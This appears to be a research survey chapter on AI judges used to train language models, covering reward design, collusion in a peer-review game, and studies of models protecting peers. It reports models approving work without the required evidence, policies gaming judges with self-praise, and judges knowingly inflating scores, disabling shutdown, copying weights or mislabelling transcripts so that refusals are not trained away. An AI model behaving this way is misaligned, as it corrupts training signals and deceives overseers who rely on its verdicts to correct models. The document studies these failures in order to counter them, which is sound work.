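Rewarding the judge for correct verdicts removes its incentive to collude, but requires knowing which verdicts are correct. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) instead train the judge to tell whether an answer came from a set of good examples or from the policy. The policy's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer having come from the examples. The researchers know where each answer came from, so they can correct the judge without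 knowing how good the policy's answer is.

If $D(x,y)$ is the judge's probability that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is a reference answer, the judge's training minimises

$$-\log D(x,y_{\text{ref}})-\log\bigl(1-D(x,y_{\text{policy}})\bigr)$$

on average. Approving everything drives $D$ towards 1 for the policy's answers and makes the second term very large. The policy, by contrast, gains when $D$ rises. As in debate, the two roles pull in opposite directions, although their rewards don't add up to a fixed total.

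Bou and colleagues used separate Qwen3 models for the two roles and tested the method on tasks with answers they could check. They hid the checker from training and compared the results with using it as the reward:

| Task | Checker as reward | Smaller trained judge | Larger trained judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% |
| Combining numbers to reach a target | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% |
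| Working out a molecule's formula | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

In the multiplication task, the judge's ability to tell the policy's answers from the reference answers fell almost to chance as the policy approached perfect accuracy. That should happen when the two sets of answers match, but it would also happen if the judge were too weak to see a remaining difference. On the number puzzle, policies with smaller judges stopped improving or got worse. A developer without hidden answers to check against would struggle to tell whether the policy had matched the references or the judge had failed to see the difference.

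The same study shows that training can go wrong when the judge is frozen. In one task, the policy had to write abstracts for research papers without being told that the examples were all biomedical. A frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 judge had that information and saw a real abstract beside each generated one. The policy's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters rather than the biomedical topics the researchers wanted. With a judge that kept training, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and they remained varied.

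Training the judge alongside the policy can be unstable. If the judge gets too good too early, it rejects everything the policy writes, which leaves the policy no useful differences to learn from. Bou and colleagues therefore skipped some of the judge's updates when its accuracy was high. In their hardest experiment, on abstracts for grant proposals, they also mixed in old answers so that the judge would still detect earlier tricks, and they gradually changed the weights used for scoring. Even so, the policy's success at fooling outside judges rose and fell during training. It recovered each time, but the researchers list stability as an unsolved problem.

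One model can be both policy and judge under this kind of reward. Bou and colleagues describe an earlier method, RARO, in which a single model writes answers and also compares them with references. RARO's reported accuracy was lower than that of training with a verifiable reward. A judge that shares weights with the policy therefore doesn't have to approve everything, as long as it loses reward when it mistakes the policy's answer for the reference.

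An independent target can still be the wrong one. The grant policy was given only a title and had to write an abstract that looked real. Biomedical experts who compared its abstract with a real one mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time. But the later abstracts justified their hypotheses with preliminary findings, which the policy must have made up because it had no research results to draw on. The judge rewarded abstracts for resembling good proposals, which report findings. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both models real results in future.

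### Anchoring the judge to checkable answers

Zhou made a judge more independent without training it. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was just told to recompute the solution. Zhou also trained the policy using rewards from a version of the judge that solved each question without seeing the policy's answer. This version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the policy's accuracy barely changed.

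The judge in this experiment could solve about 93% of the questions itself, while the policy, with its reasoning restricted, solved about 20%. A model judging its own work at the limit of its ability would have no such advantage. On programming problems, committing to an answer first made the smallest judge's scores less reliable because its own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs final answers that a program can match, and it can't catch mistakes that the judge and policy share.

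Giving the judge the correct answers to a few questions can keep a much larger training run from collapsing. When Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of questions, accuracy stayed stable in the long runs that had previously collapsed. With 1%, it fell only slightly.

The choice of reward may explain why so few anchored questions were enough. Suppose that on an ordinary question the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for one solution and 0.95 for another, a difference in log-probability of about 0.04. On an anchored question, it might give 0.99 to a right answer and 0.001 to a wrong one, a difference of about 6.9. One anchored comparison could therefore affect the weights as much as about 170 ordinary ones. The anchored questions were the same kind of problem as the rest, so the experiment doesn't show that anchors in mathematics would keep a judge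 accurate on essays.

A stricter design multiplies the judge's score by a correctness check that gives 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. A wrong answer then gets no reward, however lenient the judge is, and the judge's score only affects which right answers are preferred. This works only where every answer can be checked.

Developers also mix the two kinds of reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training a model to predict how computer systems respond to an agent's actions. An AI judge scored the predictions on five criteria, and for some of the data a program also checked whether they were correct. The team combined the judge and the checks in a ratio of nine to one and called the checks an "objective anchor". The report's description of the reward identifies the judge only as "an LLM judge", so it does not show that the model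 graded itself.

The policy still tried to raise the judge's score by inserting claims into its predictions that an operation had succeeded and every field was correct. If the reward for each prediction is a weighted sum of the two scores in the nine-to-one ratio, the check wouldn't always outweigh the gain from this self-praise. Both scores have a maximum of 25. An honest prediction that passes the check and gets 15 from the judge would receive $0.9\times15+0.1\times25=16$. A false one that fails the check but gets 20 from the judge because of its self-praise would receive $0.9\times20+0.1\times0=18$. The team also told the judge to require exact matches wherever the output was predictable, so that self-praise there earned nothing, and hid the policy's private reasoning from the judge.

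## Reviewers that learn to approve unchecked work

When nearly all the work is good, even a judge rewarded for correct verdicts, rather than for approvals, can get most of the reward by approving everything without checking it. Shi, Zhang and Yang built a game in which language models learn to do this within a few rounds (*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, 2026). In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues explain why the models do it and train one model to stop.

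### The peer-review game

Two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes. In each episode they work on separate tasks, such as checking whether a short program meets its specification or answering a question from a database. Each saves an answer and a *log*, the full record of its tool calls and their results. They then exchange messages for five rounds, and each accepts or rejects the other's work.

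An agent may accept only if it has received the other agent's complete log. A log usually has between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, but five messages of up to 200 characters each can carry only about 1,000. The agents therefore can't send each other complete logs, so the rule always requires them to reject.

The reward does not depend on whether the agents follow this rule. Each verdict that is correct about the work adds 10 points, and both agents receive the total, so unlike debaters, they always gain or lose together. After each episode, the agents see their reward and learn whether each verdict was right. They write private notes about the reasons and remember the whole history in later episodes.

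An episode is collusive if both agents accept without the log. Luo and colleagues report that Shi, Zhang and Yang saw this at least once in 93.6% of games across ten models. They also rescored the published transcripts for ten of the fifty task sequences:

| Model | Collusive episodes | Games with any collusion | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 88.5% |
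| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 100% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 90% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 90% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 40% | 86.0% |

The agents start out obeying the rule. Luo and colleagues ran ten games of their own with Qwen3.6-27B, and the number of games in which both agents accepted rose as follows:

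| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Collusive games, of 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

### Why approval pays

Suppose Bob's work is right with probability $p$ and Alice doesn't have his log. Her verdict earns, on average,

$$10p \text{ if she accepts,} \qquad 10(1-p) \text{ if she rejects.}$$

Accepting has the higher expected score whenever $p$ is above one half. Qwen3.6-27B solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. Over ten episodes, an agent that accepts everything can expect 87 points from its own verdicts, while one that follows the rule can expect 13. It is also told that its verdict was wrong in almost nine episodes out of ten.

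The agents are instructed to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, but they get feedback only on whether their verdicts matched the truth. Their private notes show them adjusting to this feedback. After several rejections, one wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". In the published transcripts, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted without a log. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 64% of the time after such a note, compared with 11% after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97% and 0%.

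If the formula is right, models that do better work should also be more lenient reviewers, because their partners are right more often. The five models that solved more than 88% of their tasks colluded in 77% of episodes on average, compared with 49% for the other five. This fits the prediction, but ten models is a small sample, and Gemini 3.7 Flash colluded the most despite having the second-lowest success rate.

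### A habit in memory

The weights stay fixed throughout the game, so the habit must come from the text that the agents carry between episodes. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, using only the program-checking tasks and two rounds of messages. Cahyono saved 15 games per model right after both agents accepted for the second time, then resumed each game under several conditions.

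When the agents learned that rewards had stopped, they still colluded in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes. When Cahyono stopped the reward and wiped both agents' memories, they never colluded. When only one agent lost its memory, that agent went back to rejecting everything, while its partner still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. The models were the same each time, so only the remembered text can explain the difference.

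However, a memory wipe doesn't remove the incentive to collude. With the reward still in place, all 15 DeepSeek pairs were colluding again within five episodes of a complete wipe. Making the rule possible to follow worked better. Once the agents could send complete logs, those that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work with planted faults.

Deleting only the private notes had little effect, and the pairs still colluded in 66% to 100% of episodes. The notes may help collusion start, but once it is established, the agents can pick it up from the rest of their history.

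In a small set of tests with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono also looked for signs that the agents were protecting each other. An auditor asked each agent whether the log had arrived, and a truthful "no" would take 10 points from its partner. Colluding agents told the truth all 60 times. When Bob admitted that his work might be wrong and asked Alice to accept it as a favour, she accepted 2 of 27 faulty pieces. The collusion therefore looks tacit rather than deliberate. The agents also still relied on some evidence. They accepted summaries in place of logs, but when no messages could get through, they accepted the work only 4 times in 60.

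### Training a judge on outcomes

A frozen judge that reads each answer without any history can't drift in this way. A judge in training can, because weight updates would do what memory does in the game. Suppose a judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and can't examine the work. If it accepts with probability $a$, and one adjustable number $\theta$ sets $a$ as in the earlier example of the critic, the average update follows

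$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = a(1-a)(2p-1).$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above one half, so training pushes the judge towards accepting everything. Wiping its memory would no longer help. Luo and colleagues argue mathematically that an outcome reward would reinforce collusion, but they did not train a model on one.

Most judges can examine the work, at least to some extent. Suppose a judge's check accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. It then gives the correct verdict with probability $pt+(1-p)(1-f)$, while approving everything is correct with probability $p$. The check earns more only if

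$$\frac{1-f}{1-t} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

To do better than approving everything, the check must reject wrong answers much more often than it rejects right ones. At $p=0.87$ it must do so 6.7 times as often, and at $p=0.99$, 99 times as often. A judge that catches 30% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good answers falls short even at $p=0.87$, where its verdicts are correct 86.6% of the time, compared with 87% if it approved everything. Outcome training would therefore teach this judge to stop using the check, even though the check finds errors.

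Penalizing long reasoning can also teach a judge to approve work unchecked. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide whether scientific answers matched a reference, and deducted reward if its reasoning ran past a set length. Their judge still performed well, but suppose a perfect check led to a deduction of 0.05. Before that deduction, checking would raise the average reward by $1-p$ compared with approving everything, where $p$ is the share of answers the policy gets right. Once $p$ rose above 95%, the judge would earn more by not checking, and it would have a reason to check again only after the policy got worse.

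A developer with an answer key could train the judge on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Approving everything would then earn no more than rejecting everything. Keeping the numbers equal is harder when the judge learns alongside a policy, because the share of right answers rises as the policy improves.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest training evidence in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They trained Qwen models to compare two answers, list their reasons and pick the better one. They rewarded one group of judges for picking the answer people preferred. For the other group, they multiplied that reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched those of human experts.

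During training, judges rewarded only for picking the preferred answer learned to pick it about as well as judges who were also rewarded for their reasons. Before training, a judge gave about 25% of the experts' reasons. This rose to 37% when reasons were rewarded too, but fell to 21% when only the answer was. In the answer-only group, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues conclude that these judges replaced laborious checking with easier cues that earned nearly the same reward.

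These judges had to choose between two answers, so they couldn't approve everything, and a judge's written reasons may not determine its verdict. But the change in the judges also affected the policies trained with them. A new policy trained with the judge that had learned to give good reasons scored 69% on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 62% for one trained with the other judge.

AI judges may lean towards approval before anyone trains them on outcomes. *OSReward* (2026) examines judges that decide whether an agent operating a computer has completed its task. Each judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task as a success, which accounted for at least 48% of its mistakes.

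### Why a penalty for bad approvals is not enough

An obvious remedy is to punish the judge more when it approves bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection earns −1 and a wrong acceptance earns $-(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is an extra penalty. Without evidence, the average rewards are

$$\text{accept: } p-(1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject: } (1-p)-p.$$

Setting them equal gives the penalty at which accepting stops paying:

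$$\lambda^* = \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

| Share of work that is right | Extra penalty needed |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The penalty needed grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. To set it, a developer would have to know $p$, which varies between tasks and changes as the policy learns. Large penalties also make training erratic. If $p$ is 99%, then in 99 of every 100 episodes an agent that accepts everything would earn 1, and in the other it would lose 197. Most updates would still favour accepting, but an occasional one would push very strongly against it.

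A judge can also become harder to evaluate as the policy it grades improves. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied judges that check only one of several requirements. One judge checked only whether answers to mathematics questions used the required format. As the policy mastered the format, the judge's measured ability to separate successful answers from failures fell from 0.92 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The judge could still spot badly formatted answers almost perfectly, but most of the remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format. In another task, the same measure ranked a perfect judge below an imperfect one. A developer who relied on this measure might replace a good judge because the policy had improved.

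### Rewarding the evidence

Luo and colleagues made the training reward depend on whether the log had arrived:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete log received, work is right | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns 1 more than accepting no matter how often the other agent is right, so the developer doesn't need to estimate $p$ or tune a penalty. If the agents can send their logs, the reviewer can do better than rejecting everything, because a correct verdict based on a log earns 1 and a rejection without one earns nothing.

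An ordinary program checks whether the log has arrived. It cuts the log into pieces of 50 characters and requires at least 99% of them to appear word for word in the messages. No AI judge takes part in this step, so persuasion can't change the result.

Cahyono tried a similar incentive inside the game, without training. An agent lost 10 points whenever it accepted without the log, which should make accepting worth −1.3 points and rejecting +1.3 if its partner is right 87% of the time. Over four episodes, the deduction had no statistically clear effect on any of the three models. When a message explained it, GPT-6-Luna's collusion fell to 19% of episodes, but DeepSeek's fell only to 82% and Gemini's to 86%. Luo and colleagues instead used the new reward only for weight updates, and their agents still saw the original feedback, which favoured accepting.

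### Credit for each step

A game involves hundreds of calls to the model, only a few of which are verdicts, so a single score for the whole game can reward the wrong step. Suppose an agent in one pair's game rejects twice without the log and then accepts, for a total of −1. In three other runs of the same tasks, that agent accepts twice and then rejects, for a total of −2 in each. The average across the four runs is −1.75, so the first run has an advantage of +0.75, and training would reinforce every step in it, including the final acceptance.

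Luo and colleagues instead compared each step with the same step in the other runs. In the third episode of this example, the rewards are −1, 0, 0 and 0, so the acceptance has an advantage of −0.75 and becomes less likely. They chose the reward for each kind of step according to what it affects:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Its own reward from the table above |
| Message | Average of both agents' verdict rewards |
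| Private note | Reward for the agent's next verdict |
| Work on its own task | +1 if the answer is right, −1 if it is wrong |

The last row gives the agent credit for task work. The same weights do the work and review it, so training them only to review can make them worse at the work. After four updates, a version without this credit solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method. It also colluded in 25.0% of episodes, compared with 8.3% for the full method.

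### What the training achieved

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-episode games, using forty of the task sequences, and tested it on the other ten. In ten-episode games, collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%. Task success, measured both with and without the limit on sending logs, was 87.0% before training and 86.5% after, a difference well within the margin of error. The effect on collusion lasted beyond the six episodes used in training. In episodes 7 to 10, the original model colluded 39 times out of 40 and the trained model once.

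The trained agents faced more pressure to give in than the original agents because they rejected more often. Across the ten games, they learned 164 times that a rejection had been wrong, compared with 50 times for the original agents. The trained agents wrote notes loosening the rule after 32% of these rejections, compared with 78% for the original agents, and acted on such a note in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72%. In the single collusive episode, one agent had planned to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine".

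Luo and colleagues also paired a trained agent with an untrained one, to test whether trained agents avoid collusion only when their partner is trained too. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The untrained one did so in 69.0%, close to the 72.5% it reached with another untrained agent. The training therefore still worked with a lenient partner but had little effect on that partner. The untrained agent became lenient even though its partner rarely accepted its work without the log, which also supports the explanation based on feedback.

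The trained model also followed the rule when the researchers reworded it or changed the message limit to 100 or 400 characters. In six-episode games under these conditions, the original model colluded in 40% to 52% of episodes and the trained model in at most 1.7%.

### What a fixed check cannot confirm

All these results come from one training run, one environment and ten test sequences. The variations kept the same kinds of task and the same basic rule, so they don't show that the model would follow a different rule about evidence.

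The program also confirms only that the log arrived, so the reviewer might still not read it. Once the reviewer has the log, its reward depends on the outcome again. Approving every log unread earns $p-(1-p)$, or 0.74 at $p=0.87$, while reading every log and judging it perfectly earns 1. Reading therefore adds at most $2(1-p)$, which shrinks as the work improves, as in ordinary outcome training.

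The results don't rule out this problem. Luo and colleagues report that the share of faulty work the agents rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%, but most of the gain comes from games in which the log couldn't arrive and the trained agents rejected nearly everything. When the agents could send logs, the published figures imply that the trained reviewers still accepted 15 of 28 faulty pieces, compared with 18 of 26 for the original model. Some of those acceptances came without a complete log, since the trained agents accepted without one in 33.0% of verdicts, down from 47.5%. The strict check exaggerates this figure, because many of these acceptances followed a log that was nearly complete or had only formatting errors.

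The method needs evidence that a program can recognise and agents can't forge. Test results or source data could qualify if the developer records them outside the agents' control. Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs, and note that some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had faked tool calls in their own transcripts. The developer also needs a way to tell whether the work was right, both to reward verdicts based on a log and to give credit for task work. For an essay or a research plan, a program may be unable to check either the evidence or the answer.

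Mathematical proofs fall in between, because they have no final answer to match but experts can agree on their errors. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to list the problems in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. They first rewarded it only for matching experts' scores, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and listing invented errors.

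They therefore trained a second judge to check whether the listed errors existed and justified the score, and multiplied the first judge's reward by the second's rating. The average rating of the first judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. Since the second judge's ratings both helped set the reward and measured the improvement, some of the rise could come from the first judge learning to write what the second rates highly. But the second judge has the easier task, because checking a stated error takes less skill than finding one.

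In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues used this system to label new proofs without human labelers. If repeated attempts found no error that the second judge confirmed, the proof received full marks and became training data for the next judge. They report that these labels agreed well with experts' verdicts. Still, an error that every attempt missed would enter the training data as part of a proof labeled correct, and the next judge would be rewarded for approving it.

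## Models that knowingly protect related models when grading

The agents in the peer-review game approved work without knowing whether it was good, whereas a judge that colludes deliberately knows the work is bad. In experiments from 2026, several leading models knowingly gave false verdicts when true ones would have caused another AI system to be shut down or a behaviour they approved of to be trained away. None of these experiments used the verdicts to train a model.

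### When a low score shuts down a colleague

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave AI agents tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another agent's shutdown. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that the researchers tested seven models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three open models from Chinese companies. Nobody told the models to protect the other agent.

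Two of the six scenarios tested whether a grader, which the study calls the critic, would inflate a score. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes both. In the first, the critic summarised a year of financial data for the other agent and graded the agent from A to C. The data showed steady losses, so the company's guidelines required a C, which triggered the agent's shutdown. In the second, the critic marked 20 of the agent's answers, which were bad enough to put it below the retirement threshold. The remaining scenarios tested whether critics would disable the shutdown mechanism, behave differently when unwatched, or copy the other agent's weights to a safe server.

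Before grading, the critic could learn how well it had worked with the other agent. A company file or a memory summary listed a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of ten for their relationship.

The best evidence that some critics knew they were misgrading is the reasoning they wrote on a scratchpad after the researchers told them nobody would monitor it. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right, and reasoned that this would lift the other agent above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused the task, which withholds a score but doesn't falsify one, and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.

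The study's most striking percentages measure sabotage, not how often a critic inflates a score. Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. For grading, *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) gives only a rough ranking, in which Gemini 3 Pro misrepresented results the most and GPT-5.2 did so consistently but moderately.

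The replication reran the study's main tests on five of the models. In most scenarios, critics again protected peers more when the relationship had been good. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same code, perhaps because Google had changed the model. The 99.7% figure may therefore no longer hold.

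### Loyalty, role-play or reluctance to do harm

The models may have been playing a role. The scenarios take place at a fictional company called OpenBrain, and a file with trust scores and an impending shutdown could easily prompt a model to act as a loyal colleague. Kahn reports that the study lists role-play as one possible explanation, along with imitation of the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models.

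Google DeepMind researchers had already raised a related doubt about experiments in which models resisted their own shutdown. They found that the resistance came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal, and that it almost disappeared when the prompts didn't do this. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. That answers Google DeepMind's point, but a scenario can suggest a role without stressing a goal. A critic that is only playing a role still gives a false score, so the role-playing objection matters mainly for predicting what happens in ordinary training, where a judge usually sees an answer and a rubric instead of a story.

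The peer's history explains only part of the effect. All seven models gave some protection even to peers they had worked badly with, and the replication also found that critics favoured peers regardless of their relationship. A frozen judge has no history with the policy, so the high rates for trusted peers probably don't predict its behaviour well.

The replication tested whether critics were loyal to other AI systems by replacing the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the critics protected humans and AI agents to a similar extent. A general reluctance to cause harm could therefore explain the inflated scores, without any special concern for AI or for related models. The replication didn't vary whether the peer came from the critic's own model family.

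Protecting peer models does not seem to require much strategic skill. Among Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion to 397 billion weights, the smaller ones tended to protect their peers more. Greater reasoning effort increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. For the scenarios about copying weights, another AI model classified the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved. In 99% of them, Kimi recognised the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead.

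### Anthropic's test for self-favouring judges

Anthropic has tested whether models knowingly choose options that favour themselves when they should judge neutrally. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) call this *self-preferential bias*. It was one of four behaviours they measured in *Bloom*, which introduced a tool that turns a description of a behaviour into many test scenarios, runs them and scores the results. For example, the model might have to pick the best of several abstracts for a research paper, one of which it had supposedly written.

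They ran 300 such scenarios on each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios and scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 7 counted as biased. In a closer look at four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased, as it had been in a similar test in Anthropic's system card for that model. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

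The definition requires the model to act knowingly, which the test can't establish. The options are meant to be equally good, so a model that picks its own abstract isn't approving work it knows to be bad. The test also concerns the model's own work, not that of related models. Opus 4.1 scored the behaviour of all the models, including itself, although its scores across a range of behaviours had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

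Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it could reason for longer, because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. Gupta and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 showed less bias in conversations where it seemed to suspect it was being tested, so the rate of bias in ordinary use may be higher than they measured.

### Labels chosen for their effect on training

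A later experiment came much closer to deliberate collusion. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report on Anthropic's alignment blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had AI judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds. In ten, the operator wanted help with experiments meant to cause distress in AI systems, and in the other eight, the operator wanted help with mass surveillance. The judges had to say whether Sonnet 4.6 had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant", however good the reason for refusing.

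The researchers varied what they told the judges about how their labels would be used. In the standard version, transcripts labelled non-compliant would become negative examples to discourage similar behaviour in future models, so correctly labelling a refusal would help train future models not to refuse. In the reversed version, transcripts labelled compliant would become the negative examples. A third version left out the consequence of the label but still described the judge as part of a training pipeline. Each judge made 90 calls per version.

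| Judge | Wrong labels when the correct one would discourage refusals | Wrong labels with no stated consequence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% |

In the reversed version, the error rate was 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8. The transcripts and the correct label hadn't changed, so a failure to recognise refusals can't explain the difference. Some judges also explained their reasoning. Mythos Preview wrote that the literal answer was non-compliant, noted that this would teach future models not to refuse, and chose the other label. Opus 4.8 described the correct label as "training future versions of me to avoid doing what I just did".

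Judges sometimes gave wrong labels for another reason. When the prompt stated no consequence, they often argued that a refusal complied with some higher rule, such as the developer's ethical guidelines. Lynch and colleagues ruled out this argument by specifying that an ethical refusal still counted as non-compliance. Mythos Preview's error rate in the standard version then fell to 6.7%, but it gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to choose. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time.

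The researchers also tried the original wording with a third option, to decline. Most Claude judges usually declined, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. With the consequence reversed, no Claude judge gave the wrong label in more than 3.3% of calls. The errors by Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 under the original wording are the strongest evidence of deliberate mislabelling, because both judges could have avoided the conflict by declining.

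The same thing happened in longer tasks. Lynch and colleagues had models audit another model over a whole simulated conversation and then label its behaviour. When a correct label would discourage refusals, Opus 4.6 gave a wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven and GPT-5.4 in none. When the consequence was reversed, none of the 30 runs ended in a wrong label.

Judges from other developers had far lower error rates in the original test: 11.1% for GPT-5.5, 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.2% for DeepSeek V4 and 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. But the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important. A GPT or Gemini judge might mislabel transcripts about other issues, so these figures aren't a fair ranking of developers.

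The experiment also doesn't show whether the judges were loyal to their model family or agreed with its behaviour, because every refusal came from a Claude model and the prompt told each judge that the labels were for its own developer's pipeline. The judges' reasoning suggests agreement more than loyalty, since several objected to training any model to obey harmful orders. A direct test would be to tell a Claude judge that its labels would train a competitor's model. If it still protected the refusals, loyalty to the model family wouldn't explain why.

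### Leniency without a stated reason

Other judges changed their verdicts without any sign that they knew why. *Context Over Content* (2026) kept 1,520 responses fixed and varied one sentence about the consequences of the scores. The three judges, which made 18,240 judgments, were more lenient when told that low scores would lead to a model being retrained or decommissioned. In the worst case, detection of unsafe content fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30%, which implies a fall from about 33% to 23%.

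The judges' written reasoning never mentioned the consequence, so a developer who read it would have missed the bias. The reasoning also doesn't show whether the judges were protecting the model on purpose. They became more lenient even when the sentence was about deployment, where a judge concerned for users should have been stricter. Perhaps any mention of consequences makes these judges more cautious about condemning an answer.

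Anthropic's published risk ratings are too broad to show how fairly its models grade one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept it at "low". These ratings are based on Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which includes Claude's review of the company's case that misalignment risk is under control. Claude has a conflict of interest in that review, like the one in Lynch and colleagues' experiment, because the conclusion affects models in its own family.

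### What deliberate collusion in training would require

A judge could collude with a policy through its scores only if it recognised the policy's work, had a reason to favour the policy, and graded some of the policy's answers more leniently than others.

The researchers in these experiments gave most judges the information they needed to recognize a related model. Potter and colleagues' critics knew which agent they were grading, and Lynch and colleagues told most of their judges how the labels would be used. A judge that sees only the text may not know which model wrote it. In the preference leakage experiments, judges did no better than chance at identifying answers by their own student models. But in reinforcement learning, all the answers come from the policy, so the judge doesn't need to identify them. It only has to work out that it is scoring a model in training, and Lynch and colleagues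 warn that a rubric or dataset name could reveal this.

Dietrich proposes removing model names from everything a supervising model reads, but hasn't tested whether this works. It might help if a judge bases its grades on which model wrote the answer, but it wouldn't help against one that protects a behaviour, because the behaviour is visible in the answer itself. Ansari and colleagues also found that hiding names did little to reduce unintended self-preference in their medical judges.

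The evidence that models have a reason to favour the policy is stronger. In simulations, some critics wrote that they wanted to save a peer, and some judges wrote that they wanted to preserve a behaviour. These two motives would have different effects in training.

A judge that wants to keep a peer as it is can do so in the shutdown scenarios by giving it a higher score. In reinforcement learning, however, passing only some of the peer's wrong answers would change it. To prevent any change, the judge would have to give every answer the same score, which wouldn't teach the peer any mistakes. The inflated grades in the peer-preservation study are therefore weak evidence that a protective judge would corrupt a policy.

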